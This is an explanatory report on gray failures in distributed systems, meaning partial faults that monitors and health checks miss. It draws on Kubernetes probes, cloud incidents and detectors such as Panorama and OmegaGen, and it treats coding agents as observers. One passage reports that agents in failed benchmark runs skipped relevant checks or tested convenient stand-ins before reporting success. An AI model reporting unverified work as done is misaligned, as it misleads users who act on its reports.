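# Gray failure and the self-assessment of coding agents

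## What is a gray failure?

A gray failure is a partial fault in a computer system that harms some users while the system's monitors report it healthy. The term comes from cloud computing, where thousands of machines share the work of many customers and automatic monitors decide which machines need a restart. Engineers used the term loosely for years before Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) defined it precisely in *Gray Failure*, based on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They judged from their experience there that such faults were behind most service incidents.

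The definition also fits coding agents, a newer kind of monitor. A coding agent is a language model that works on software with some independence. It reads and edits files, runs commands, tests the result, and then writes a work report telling its user what it did and what it established. When an agent reports in good faith that a service works but some of the service's users still get errors, the agent, like the cloud monitor, has missed a failure that those users experience.

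### Faults that stop a machine and faults that do not

The easiest fault to handle is a complete halt. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, described an ideal "fail-stop" processor. It halts before any other processor can see the effect of an error, every other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another processor can read it and take over the work. Schneider added that real processors have none of these properties and that most are not even good approximations. Many standard techniques for surviving faults, such as having a backup server take over from a halted primary, still assume fail-stop behavior. The opposite extreme is the "Byzantine" fault, in which a component may do anything.

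Many real faults fall between normal operation and a complete stop. A network switch loses 2% of its packets at random. A disk answers every request, but slowly. A server short of memory spends its time moving data to and from disk. A program swallows an exception, which means it catches an error, discards it and carries on, so the interrupted work never gets done. The component is still running in each case, so a monitor that checks only whether it is running will find nothing wrong.

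Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, examined 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five widely used server programs. In 48 of them, some function was stuck while the process stayed responsive enough to send its heartbeat, the regular "still alive" message that many monitors rely on. Another 17 made some operation very slow; after one database upgrade, read times rose from 6 milliseconds to more than 100. Fifteen lost or corrupted data, or returned wrong results, without reporting an error. Most of the failures, 71, occurred only with a particular environment, input or fault in another process, which makes them hard to find by testing before release. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours. The sample came from bug reports that developers had marked as critical, so it represents serious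 partial failures rather than typical ones.

A partial fault is not yet a gray failure. It becomes one when the monitors miss it and somebody else does not.

### Two views of the same system

Huang and colleagues' model has four roles. The system might be a storage service or a data center's network. The observer gathers evidence about the system's health from probes it sends and reports it receives. The reactor acts on the observer's conclusion, for example by restarting a machine. The applications are whatever uses the system, such as a website, an analytics job, another system, or a human operator. One program can fill two of these logical roles. Applications also gather evidence about the system by using it.

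One of the Azure cases illustrates the roles. Customers rent virtual machines, several of which share one physical machine. A small program inside each virtual machine sends heartbeats to a second program on the same physical machine, which reports to a central controller. If a virtual machine crashes, the heartbeats stop and the controller reboots it. In the incident, a virtual machine lost its network connection. Its heartbeats kept arriving because they didn't need the network to reach the second program, so the controller listed the virtual machine as good and took no action, even though the customer could not log in. According to Adrian Colyer's review *Gray failure*, recovery in such incidents began only when a user reported the problem.

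A system suffers a gray failure, by the 2017 definition, when at least one application finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. That is one of four combinations:

| | All applications find the system healthy | At least one application finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | Healthy, or a minor hidden fault | **Gray failure** |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Crash or other fail-stop fault |

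Differential observability is the general condition in which two observers of one system see different states of health. It also occurs in the lower left cell, where it does little harm. For example, a disk fails, a spare takes over, and the monitor logs the event, but no customer notices. In the gray cell, the monitor detects no failure, so the reactor does not act.

A system's monitor and the applications that use the system can disagree about its health even when both have accurate evidence. *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives an example in which three applications send requests to a shared system, and the requests take 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds on average. The system's monitor tracks the overall average, which is 53 milliseconds, and raises an alarm if it goes above 60. If the first application's requests slow to 70 milliseconds, a 40% increase that may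 be enough to make them time out, the overall average rises to just under 60. The monitor measures this average accurately and raises no alarm.

Murat Demirbas, a distributed-systems researcher, questioned whether the idea needs a name. He argued in *Paper review. Gray Failure* that the engineers never specified what "healthy" meant, and that if they had, they would have built checks for it. This seems right for some cases. Huang and colleagues call a gray failure extrinsic when the observer's monitoring is poor and a better check would fix the problem. But they also describe intrinsic gray failures, in which each component has only a partial view and no single check is at fault. An example from AWS fits this description. The network between two groups of data centers falters, and some connections from servers in one group to a database in the other fail. The servers and the load balancer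 in front of them still pass their status checks, and the database service detects no problem with the database. Each of these results is correct, because the fault is in the path between the components.

A complete specification would also have to define in advance whether 2% packet loss counts as a failure, and engineers disagree about such cases. Before offering their own definition, Huang and colleagues listed informal ones, including "If everyone agrees it is a problem, it is not a gray failure."

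### From minor fault to outage

Faults move between the cells of the table. Typically, the system first suppresses a minor fault, then degrades in a way that users notice but the observer does not, and finally suffers a full outage that both notice. In a memory leak, for example, a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. At first there is memory to spare, then requests slow down, and finally the program crashes. Even monitoring the right quantity may not help. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the failure detector Panorama, cites an Amazon outage that began with a leak. Amazon monitored memory use, but the monitor raised no alarm because engineers had found it hard to choose a threshold for a system whose normal use kept changing.

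A system can also move in and out of gray failure repeatedly. In an Azure storage incident, one data server had almost run out of free space, but a bug kept the storage manager from registering the shortage, so it kept sending the server data to write. The server crashed, rebooted with its disk still nearly full, and received more writes. Whenever the server was running, customers' machines hit errors but the manager counted it as healthy; the manager detected the failure only while the server was down. After repeated crashes, the manager classified the server as beyond repair and removed it, but this came too late to help. The remaining servers had to take over its data, which pushed them toward the same shortage, and the failures spread.

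*Gray Failures*, a review on the engineering blog The Paper Trail, argues that this cascade would have happened even with perfect detection, because removing a full server always adds load to the others. That is a fair point about the last step, where the reaction was wrong, but it is less convincing about the earlier steps, because a manager that had detected the shortage could have stopped sending writes to the server before it crashed.

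### Why spare parts can make it worse

Redundancy is the usual defense against faults, and it works when a component stops completely. A data center's network has several core switches, and if one stops, the routing protocols send traffic through the others. But the protocols typically keep using a switch that is still running and dropping packets at random.

How much this hurts depends on the application. A request that needs a single round trip crosses few switches, and adding more switches hardly changes its chance of meeting the bad one. A search engine is different: its front-end server splits each request among many back-end servers and waits for nearly all of them. Suppose there are *n* core switches and the front end sends *m* messages, each through a switch picked at random. One message misses a given switch with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the chance that at least one of the *m*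 messages crosses it is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*.

With 10 switches and 20 messages, the chance that at least one message crosses the bad switch is 88%. With 10 switches and 1,000 back-end servers, the example that the storage blog StorageMojo uses, it is almost certain. A message that crosses the bad switch does not always lose a packet, but about 100 of the 1,000 messages will cross it. At 2% loss, the chance that all 100 get through is only about 13%, so one bad switch slows nearly every search.

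Having more switches also makes it more likely that at least one is bad. If each of *n* switches is in this state with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the probability that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, this is about 10% with 10 switches and 33% with 40.

Demirbas replies that this is not redundancy, because redundancy means that some of the parts are enough, and the search succeeds only if every part does. He has a point about the term. But the same switches do provide redundancy against a halt, because a halted switch is detected and taken out of use, whereas one that drops packets at random is not.

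### The coding agent as an observer

A coding agent gathers evidence about a system by running tests, sending requests and reading logs. The user or automated release process that receives its report then acts on it by closing the ticket or releasing the new version. In the gray failure model, the agent is an observer and the recipient is the reactor. Unlike an ordinary monitor, the agent has often made the change it is judging and chosen the checks itself.

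An agent's evidence also depends on which part of the system it tests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every failed agent run. In 75.3% of them, the agent either skipped a relevant check of the path a user's request takes or tested something more convenient instead, such as a helper function or a stand-in for the real component. An internal routine could pass the agent's own test while the live service behaved as before. Because the 75.3% figure covers only failed runs, it doesn't measure how often agents fail or how many successful runs skipped the same checks.

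Similar gaps appear in systems that run for months. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, which kept passing through most of the incidents. People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output. The study covers one system, described by its own operator, and includes only incidents with a silent phase, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all faults were silent. It does show that a system can pass thousands of checks and still fail when none of them covers what the user receives.

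Some researchers apply the term to the agents themselves. *MeshHeal* (2026) uses it for an agent that still answers its neighbors in the correct format but has become worse at solving some tasks. This report is about agents that may be working perfectly but can misjudge the state of something else.

The rest of this report uses one small example. A web service runs as 20 identical copies, or replicas. A program called a load balancer distributes incoming requests equally among them. It also sends each copy regular health checks, which are requests that test whether the copy responds, and stops sending traffic to any copy that doesn't answer. A user asks a coding agent to correct the service's configuration. The agent makes the correction and rolls it out, but one copy keeps running on the old configuration and fails every user request it receives, which is 5% of the total. That copy still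 answers its health checks, so all 20 copies pass. The agent sends one test request, which happens to reach one of the 19 good copies. The agent gets the right answer and reports that the service works.

This is an extrinsic gray failure, since a check that compared the configuration of all 20 copies would have found it. Customers will also disagree about it. Someone whose page makes a single request gets an error one time in 20, reloads and probably forgets it. A page that makes 20 separate requests will hit at least one error in 64% of visits, by the same calculation used for the switches.

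Something close to this happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. Nobody reviewed the installation. On August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth ran obsolete code that kept sending orders to the market without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight built up positions that cost it more than $460 million. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

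## What does a passing health check establish?

In the 20-copy example, the broken copy passes its health checks because answering a health check is a different job from serving a customer. How much the two jobs differ depends on the check. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running replicated services, has three standard kinds of health check, with precise rules for what counts as a pass.

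### Three probes and their rules

Kubernetes runs each program in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. One or more containers form a pod, and here each copy of the service is one pod with one container. On every machine, a program called the kubelet starts the containers and checks them with probes. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes the three kinds the kubelet can run. A startup probe gives a slow program time to start. A liveness probe checks for a program that only a restart can help, such as one in deadlock, where parts of the program wait for each other forever. A readiness probe determines whether a copy should receive traffic.

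| Probe | When the kubelet runs it | What happens on failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | After the container starts, until the first pass; the other two wait for it | The kubelet kills the container, and normally restarts it | Whether the program still works a minute later |
| Liveness | At intervals, for as long as the container runs | The same | Whether the program can do anything useful for a user |
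| Readiness | At intervals, for as long as the container runs | The container keeps running, but Kubernetes sends it no traffic until it passes again | Whether its answers are right |

The developer chooses one of four ways for the kubelet to probe a container. The kubelet can run a command inside the container, and the probe passes if the command exits with code 0. It can open a network connection, and the probe passes even if the program closes the connection immediately. It can call a standard health-checking procedure, and the probe passes if the returned status is "SERVING". Or it can request a web page, and the probe passes if the status code is from 200 to 399.

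A probe of a web page passes or fails on the status code alone. A page that reads "database unavailable" passes if the program sends it with code 200. A redirect to a different host also passes, and the kubelet does not follow it. The kubelet also does not verify security certificates, so an expired certificate does not fail the probe, though it would make a browser refuse the page. By default the request goes straight to the pod's address, so it tests neither the load balancer nor the public address that customers use. If the developer has not defined a probe, Kubernetes records a success.

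The Kubernetes tutorial *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* shows how little a container may need to do to pass a health check. Its sample container creates a file, sleeps for 30 seconds, deletes the file and goes back to sleep. The liveness probe tries to read the file, so for the first 30 seconds the kubelet considers the container "alive and healthy", although the container is doing no work. This is a teaching example, but a real health page also reflects only what its developer connected it to.

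Timing matters too. By default the kubelet probes every 10 seconds, waits one second for an answer, and acts only after three failures in a row. A copy that breaks completely just after passing a probe will therefore keep receiving requests for about 30 seconds. A copy that breaks partly can keep receiving them for much longer. If each probe fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average number of probes before three in a row fail is

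(1 − *q*³) / (*q*³(1 − *q*)).

A copy that fails half of its probes reaches the failure threshold after 14 probes on average, or a little over two minutes. At a 10% failure rate it takes 1,110 probes, or about three hours, and at 2% it takes about 15 days. With a readiness probe, a single pass then puts the copy back in service by default, so a copy that fails 10% of its probes would typically be out of service for about 10 seconds every three hours.

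One good reason for this tolerance is that a badly designed liveness probe can restart containers under heavy load. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this leaves more work for the remaining containers and can make them fail too.

### Shallow checks and deep checks

A shallow check establishes that the process responds. A deep check also establishes that the process's dependencies respond, for example by connecting to its database. Local checks fall between the two and test resources on the server itself, such as free disk space. Shallow checks also vary in what they cover. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* explains, for example, that the basic status checks on Amazon's virtual machines do not monitor the software, operating system or file system inside the machine.

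A component can pass a health check before it is able to do its job, as happened in an Azure incident on September 30, 2026 (Microsoft, *Azure status history*, 2026). Azure was updating the gateways that link customers' own networks to its cloud. Each gateway has redundant instances, so one can carry traffic while another restarts. But Azure counted restarted instances as healthy before they had recovered their routing configuration, and the update moved on to the next instance. Some customers lost their connection because neither instance could route traffic. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch the configuration, the gateways fell back on a stored copy and recovered. Microsoft plans to extend the health check to cover the routing state.

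The day before, a health check that was too deep had made an outage worse. A backend service for Azure's AI products in Sweden received about 20 times its normal traffic after a deployment emptied the caches that usually protect it. Its instances ran out of network connections. Their health check required a connection to the database, so they failed it, and Azure automatically restarted them. That left fewer instances to handle the load, and more of them failed. The database was healthy throughout, which engineers confirmed almost four hours into the incident. At 15:40 UTC they removed the database connection from the health check. The restarts stopped, and by 15:58 the service had recovered, nearly six hours after customers first saw errors.

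The instances in Sweden could not connect, so the check had detected a real fault. The mistake was to respond by restarting an instance, which did nothing about the shortage of connections on the machine it ran on.

The main argument against using deep checks everywhere is that a shared dependency can make every copy of a service fail its check at the same time. A fault inside one server usually affects only that server, but if 20 copies share a database that is unreachable for longer than the threshold allows, all 20 fail. A readiness probe would then remove every copy from service, and a liveness probe would restart them all.

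The damage is greater when the check includes a dependency that the service could do without. Suppose an online shop's check covers 10 optional services, such as recommendations and reviews, and each is up 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. All 10 are up at the same time only about 99% of the time. If the outages last long enough to trip the threshold, the check will close the shop for about seven hours a month when customers could still have bought things.

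Deep checks can also miss partial faults. In the AWS example from the previous section, a faulty network path breaks some connections between servers and a database. A check that opens one connection every 10 seconds and tolerates two failures in a row would nearly always pass. AWS adds that its automatic scaling service would keep launching new servers in the affected location because it detects no fault there either.

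Engineers disagree on how deep a health check should be. AWS's *Failure Management*, a guide to its load balancers, recommends deep checks, but only of dependencies that the service cannot work without. It suggests that one process test those dependencies and write the result to a file that every health check reads, so that the dependencies are not flooded with probes. If that process stops, the checks may keep reading an old result. The Kubernetes documentation suggests testing required dependencies in the readiness probe and only the program itself in the liveness probe, so that a database outage stops traffic to the program without restarting it.

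Amazon's own practice can be more cautious, according to Cui's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, which summarizes an article by the AWS engineer David Yanacek. Where nothing prevents automation from removing every server at once, the load balancer runs only shallow and local checks. A separate monitoring system tests the dependencies and calls in a person before taking drastic action. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens when every copy fails at once.

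### Failing open and failing fast

If every server fails its health check, many load balancers ignore the results and send traffic to all of them. Engineers call this failing open, and *Health checks for your target groups* describes AWS load balancers doing this. The reasoning is that 20 servers are unlikely to break separately at the same moment, so a faulty check or a problem with a shared dependency is more likely. If all the servers really are broken, sending them traffic does little further harm. Kubernetes' readiness rule has no such exception, so a pod that fails its check stops receiving traffic no matter how many others have failed.

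Failing open makes deep checks less dangerous, but it is a crude safeguard. If a flaky dependency causes 19 of 20 servers to fail, the rule as AWS states it does not apply because one server still passes, and that server receives all the traffic. Failing open also means that a server can receive traffic while failing its check, so receiving traffic does not prove that a server is healthy. According to Cui, Amazon uses failing open but remains wary of it because engineers find it hard to reason about and test fully.

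Many load balancers send each new request to the server with the fewest requests in progress, on the assumption that it has the most spare capacity. A single broken server that returns errors immediately almost always has the fewest, so it receives most new requests.

Suppose 19 good copies take 100 milliseconds per request and the broken one returns an error in 5 milliseconds. Under steady heavy load, this method keeps about the same number of requests open at every copy, so each copy's share of the traffic is proportional to how fast it finishes them. The broken copy finishes 20 requests in the time a good one takes to finish one, so its share is 20/(20 + 19), or 51%, compared with 5% if requests were distributed equally. All 20 copies could pass a shallow check while half of all requests failed. Cui passes on the remedy of delaying error responses until they take as long as successful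 ones.

### What happened in three large incidents

On October 20, 2025, AWS's load balancers in Northern Virginia removed working capacity because of faulty health checks. An outage of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, had started the previous night and left a backlog in the system that gives new machines their network configuration. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the load balancers' health-check subsystem brought new machines into service before their configuration had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers' own machines and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between pass and fail, which overloaded the health-check subsystem and triggered an automatic failover. The failover took whole groups of machines out of service.

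Customers began to see extra connection errors at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover so that the system would stop acting on the health checks. AWS says this ended the errors, but it lists the impact as lasting until 2:09 p.m., when it switched failover back on. The false alarm caused an outage of at least four hours, although false alarms usually do little harm.

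The same outage locked legitimate customers out of AWS's support site for almost three hours. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-data component whenever that component's responses were unsuccessful. This time the component returned invalid data, so the bypass did not start and the site turned customers away.

Nine days later, all the relevant checks passed before a much wider failure. Azure Front Door is Microsoft's global entry point for web traffic, with more than 200 sites. It releases each configuration change in stages, moving to the next only if error rates and response times stay within limits. According to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), a faulty configuration passed every stage on October 29. The bug was in a cleanup step that ran after the servers had reported success. By the time the servers crashed, the configuration was everywhere. It had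 also overwritten the "last known good" version that engineers keep for undoing a bad change.

The failure hit every application on the platform. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's incident report, dates it from 15:41 UTC to 00:05 the next day, almost eight and a half hours. This was not strictly a gray failure, since nobody was affected while the checks passed and everybody noticed once the servers crashed. The checks were accurate but ran too early to detect the crash. Microsoft now makes the servers finish processing a configuration before they report success, which exposes a bad one within 10 seconds at each stage. It also lengthened the rollout from 5 to 10 minutes to about 45.

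The third case was a gray failure in the full sense and lasted a month. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this initially affected 0.8% of requests. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not reveal the problem. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and 16% were affected in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on September 4, which reached all of its own platforms by September 16.

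Two other bugs overlapped with this one and made the reports more confusing, but the routing bug alone shows why an average score was a poor detector. Even if every misrouted request had failed outright, an evaluation that sampled the same traffic would at first have lost less than one percentage point. Some users had a much worse experience because routing was "sticky", so after one request reached a wrong server, their follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

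Better tests help, but they cover only the conditions under which they run. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a bug that had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, to reduce cost. Instead, it did so on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug was live from March 26 to April 10. Users' reports prompted Anthropic to investigate, but it had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

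### Twenty pods, all ready

Suppose the 20 copies in the running example are Kubernetes pods, and one still has the old configuration. The probes on that copy would give these results:

| Probe on the bad copy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Pass | The program started |
| Liveness | Pass | The program answers |
| Readiness, shallow | Pass | The health page returns code 200 under either configuration |
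| Readiness, deep | Depends on the setting | An old database address could fail it; an old pricing rule would not |

A restart might well fix this copy, because many programs read their configuration only when they start. But the liveness probe passes, so the kubelet does not restart it.

If the agent now lists the pods, Kubernetes will show 20 out of 20 ready. This rules out a typo in the new configuration that crashes the program on startup, because the pods running it would not have become ready. If the developer defined a readiness probe, the agent also knows that no pod has failed its last three checks. It does not know which configuration each pod is using or what any of them returns to a customer.

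The agent would have seen the same 20 out of 20 before it changed anything. All the copies were then running on the old configuration, and they counted as ready even though they were failing every user request.

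## How do engineers detect failures that health checks miss?

In the 20-copy example, every health check passes, but any program that sends the broken copy a real request gets an error. In 2018, Huang and colleagues built Panorama, a failure detector that collects such errors. They reasoned that the best evidence about a component's health comes from the programs that call it, because those programs depend on it for real work.

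### Turning callers into observers

Programs rarely pass this evidence on. A program that gets an error from another component typically retries, uses a cached result, resets its state or exits. It may also log the error, but engineers usually compare the logs of different programs only when they are already troubleshooting.

ZooKeeper is a service that distributed programs use to coordinate their work, and it runs as one leader with several followers. In one production incident, a ZooKeeper cluster almost froze and clients could not write any data, but the leader kept exchanging heartbeats with its followers. A database that depended on ZooKeeper timed out repeatedly, and followers that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors.

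Panorama adds the missing reports automatically. Before deployment, a static analysis tool searches the program's code, without running it, for places where one process or thread (a strand of work within a process) calls another. Only errors that arise at these calls are evidence about a different component. A program may catch such an error far from the call that caused it, in a handler that also deals with unrelated problems, so the tool changes the calls to tag any error they raise with the name of the component they called. When a handler catches a tagged error, an inserted hook reports it.

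The tool also follows the data in each reply. If the program raises an error because a reply lacks a required signature, the tool counts that as evidence against the sender. It ignores errors that could stem from the program's own data, so it misses some evidence but avoids blaming the wrong component.

Each report, which Huang and colleagues call an observation, records the observer, the component observed, the time, the operation and the result. Successful calls produce observations too. A Panorama process beside each program stores observations until they expire and exchanges them with the Panorama processes of other programs that use the same component.

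### From observations to a verdict

Panorama then has to decide whether the component is healthy. If it trusted only the latest observation, a component that failed every second request would look healthy half the time. If it treated any recent error as proof, one faulty caller could condemn a healthy component. It uses this rule instead:

1. Group the observations by observer, and within each group by context, such as reading or writing.
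2. For each observer and context, work backward from the newest observation, stopping a few steps after the status changes. Count the context as unhealthy if the newest observation is negative, or if successes are not a strict majority.
3. For each context, take a simple majority across the observers.

Suppose three programs write to the same database. For two of them, every other write fails, so never more than half succeed and both programs count writing as unhealthy. The third program's writes have all succeeded. The combined verdict, by two to one, is that writing is unhealthy, while the verdict on reading may still be healthy.

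This rule works well for faults that affect most requests of some kind. If a component fails 2% of requests at random, each observer's newest observation will usually be a success, as will nearly all the earlier ones, and the verdict will usually be healthy. The broken copy in the 20-copy example fails every user request, so the verdict on it would be clear if each observation recorded which copy handled the request. A customer's browser connects only to the load balancer, so its observations would be about the service as a whole, and 95% of them would be positive. The load balancer would be a better place for a hook because it chooses the copy for each request.

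### The failure that the first version missed

When Huang and colleagues tried an early version of Panorama on another ZooKeeper incident, it reported no failure. Applications had been timing out when they requested locks from ZooKeeper. An engineer noticed that each client had far more connections than usual and at first suspected a leak in the client software. The cause was an encryption module in the operating system that occasionally corrupted data. Linux normally verifies a checksum and discards corrupt packets, but it skipped this check in the encryption mode being used. A corrupted packet reached the leader with the wrong length for a piece of text. ZooKeeper ran out of memory trying to reserve memory for text of that length, and the thread that handles the first step of every request exited. The rest of the leader kept running and sending heartbeats, so the followers did not elect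 a new leader.

The thread that passes requests to the dead thread didn't detect the failure because it only puts each request in a queue and returns immediately. Adding to the queue succeeded every time, so Panorama's hook kept recording successes for a thread that had stopped working. The hook would have reported an error only if the queue had been full, and the queue had room for more than two billion requests.

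Huang and colleagues found that such intermediaries are common, and they describe four patterns:

| Request | Reply | Example | What the caller can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | A ZooKeeper follower asks the leader for a copy of its data and reads it from the connection | Errors and timeouts in the call, and defects in the reply |
| Through an intermediary | Direct | The ZooKeeper queue in this incident | At first, only that the intermediary took the request |
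| Direct | Through an intermediary | A Cassandra database server asks several others for data and queues the replies until it has enough | Some problems, but fewer than with a direct reply |
| Through an intermediary | Through an intermediary | A ZooKeeper follower forwards a request to the leader and later queues the leader's instruction to commit it | The least of the four |

When a request goes through an intermediary, an error is still good evidence of a fault, but a success may only mean that the intermediary works. A coding agent has the same problem when it submits a job and gets back "202 Accepted", the HTTP status code for a request that a server has accepted but not finished.

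The improved Panorama records such an interaction in two steps. When the request goes out, a hook records the status "pending", which counts only as weak evidence of health. A second hook records the outcome where it becomes known, for example where the program receives the reply or gives up waiting. A success there replaces the pending observation, but if too many observations stay pending, Panorama treats them as signs of failure. This also catches calls that never return and so never raise an error. Sometimes Panorama cannot find where the outcome becomes known, in some cases because the developers forgot to check for one. It then records nothing for that request, which is better than recording a misleading success.

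### How well Panorama works

Huang and colleagues tested Panorama on 15 gray failures that had occurred in production, which they reproduced in four data storage systems (ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase). Panorama detected all 15, taking between 0.2 and 7 seconds. The systems' own failure detectors and two detectors from earlier research caught only one of the failures within five minutes. That detection took 86 seconds, by which time the partial fault had become a complete one.

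False alarms were rare. In 25 hours of normal operation with ZooKeeper, 705 of Panorama's 797,219 verdicts were negative, all of them in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. The hooks slowed the four systems by less than 3%. A developer has to specify by hand which calls cross a boundary and which use an intermediary. For HDFS, this took one of the researchers about a day and a half.

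All 15 failures were severe, and in some, every write failed. Callers had plenty of errors to report, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well Panorama detects faults that affect a small share of requests. Panorama also depends on most callers being healthy. Its conclusion did not change when one overloaded ZooKeeper follower wrongly reported the leader as faulty, but when many followers were overloaded, it reported a healthy leader as faulty. Later work on weighing conflicting reports from observers addresses this problem.

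### Watchdogs generated from a program's own code

Callers cannot report a failure they have not yet run into, and many partial failures begin in background work that no caller is waiting for, such as cleaning up old data on disk. Lou and colleagues, who had studied 100 partial failures, built OmegaGen to detect such failures from inside the program. It generates watchdogs, which are reduced copies of parts of a program that run within it and repeatedly try its riskiest operations.

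In the incident that opens Lou and colleagues' presentation of the work, a ZooKeeper leader answered the standard query "RUOK" with "IMOK". Clients could still read data, but their writes timed out. A network problem had blocked the routine that saves a snapshot of ZooKeeper's data, and that routine was holding a lock that the threads handling writes needed.

OmegaGen first finds the loops that run as long as the program does. Within them, it keeps the operations that depend most on their surroundings, such as writing a file, sending data over a network, waiting for a lock or reserving memory. It drops sorting, arithmetic and similar steps, which developers can test before release. In the snapshot routine, it drops the code that counts records and finds the next one, and keeps the write.

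The reduced code needs realistic data, because many faults appear only with particular inputs. OmegaGen therefore inserts hooks that pass the main program's current data to the watchdog. To avoid damage, the watchdog works on a copy of any data that could change. It also writes to a test file in the same directory as the real one, so a bad disk affects both. For network connections, it normally sends only a ping, which is a much weaker test. If an operation raises an error or takes more than four seconds, the watchdog reports a failure and identifies the code it was running.

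Lou and colleagues tested the watchdogs on 22 real partial failures from six systems, seven of them from their earlier sample. Reproducing each failure took about a week. The watchdogs detected 20 of the 22, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds, and identified the exact instruction at fault in 11 cases. For comparison, the researchers wrote four other kinds of detector by hand. The best detected 11 failures, and all four together detected 14. One of the four, a version of Panorama's caller-based check, detected seven.

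This result does not contradict Panorama's 15 out of 15, because Huang and colleagues reproduced gray failures, which at least one application notices by definition. Many of the 22 failures affected internal functions or optimizations, and clients don't notice right away when those stop working.

One of the two failures that the watchdogs missed resembles the 20-copy example. A cluster had gained a new machine, but its manager's address file was out of date. The manager could not find the new machine and kept retrying, so an application it had assigned to that machine was stuck. The faulty step mostly built a data structure, and OmegaGen had not classed it as risky. The Panorama-style check detected this failure in about seven seconds, so the two methods work better together than alone.

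Watchdogs slow a system down more than Panorama's hooks do. They reduced throughput by 5.0% to 6.6% and lengthened average response times by 9% to 12%. Under heavy load, up to about 1% of the checks raised a false alarm, although validating each alarm with a second test reduced this to below 0.1%. With a time limit of 100 milliseconds instead of four seconds, the watchdog detected a stuck ZooKeeper leader in half a second, but it also raised six false alarms in five minutes.

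The watchdogs also exposed a previously unknown bug in the latest version of ZooKeeper, which occasionally hung during testing while its administration tool showed the leader working. The watchdog's report led Lou and colleagues to a flaw much like the one behind the blocked snapshot. The developers had overlooked it when they fixed the original, and they later confirmed and fixed it too.

Both tools rely mainly on errors and delays, so they are weak at detecting silent failures, in which a program returns a well-formed result that is wrong, stale or incomplete. To detect these, a checker needs some statement of the right result. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (2022) examined 109 such failures and found that most broke rules that had applied since the system's first stable release. Its tool infers rules from past failures and enforces them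 while the system runs. A system's existing tests are another source of rules. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) turned such tests into production checks, which detected 15 of 20 real silent failures.

### Hardware that is slow but still works

Some faults slow work down without producing an error or a wrong result. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports of hardware that kept running far below its normal speed, from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories. Pinpointing the fault took weeks or months in 41% of the cases, hours or days in 21%, minutes in 1%, and an unknown time in the remaining 37%. Engineers wrote the reports from memory, so minor slowdowns are probably missing.

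Hardware and network software often correct errors automatically. A disk retries a failed read, memory chips correct flipped bits, and network software resends lost packets. Each correction takes time, and the device reports no error even when corrections are frequent enough to determine how fast it runs.

In other cases, machines ran slowly because others in the same rack were drawing too much power, and engineers needed months to work this out. Gaps in monitoring also delayed diagnosis. Several organizations did not monitor network cables and assumed that a cable was fine if traffic was flowing through it. In one deployment, a bad cable cut a machine's connection from 10 gigabits per second to 100 megabits, and the problem went unresolved for almost two months. Another network lost 40% of large packets but no small ones, so a probe that sent only small packets would have missed the problem.

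One team looked for failures from the caller's side by having its client programs record response times. The team raised an alert only when a response took about 10,000 times as long as normal (100 to 200 seconds instead of 10 to 20 milliseconds), because it had found that people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

Slow hardware remains hard to detect. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. Its operators did not measure the speed of each training step, so they found slow machines only after noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others. The paper cites a study of much larger clusters in which slow components affected 59% of large training jobs and delayed them by about 35% on average. Another study it cites attributes most such slowdowns to uneven workloads rather than faulty hardware.

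### Comparing components that should behave alike

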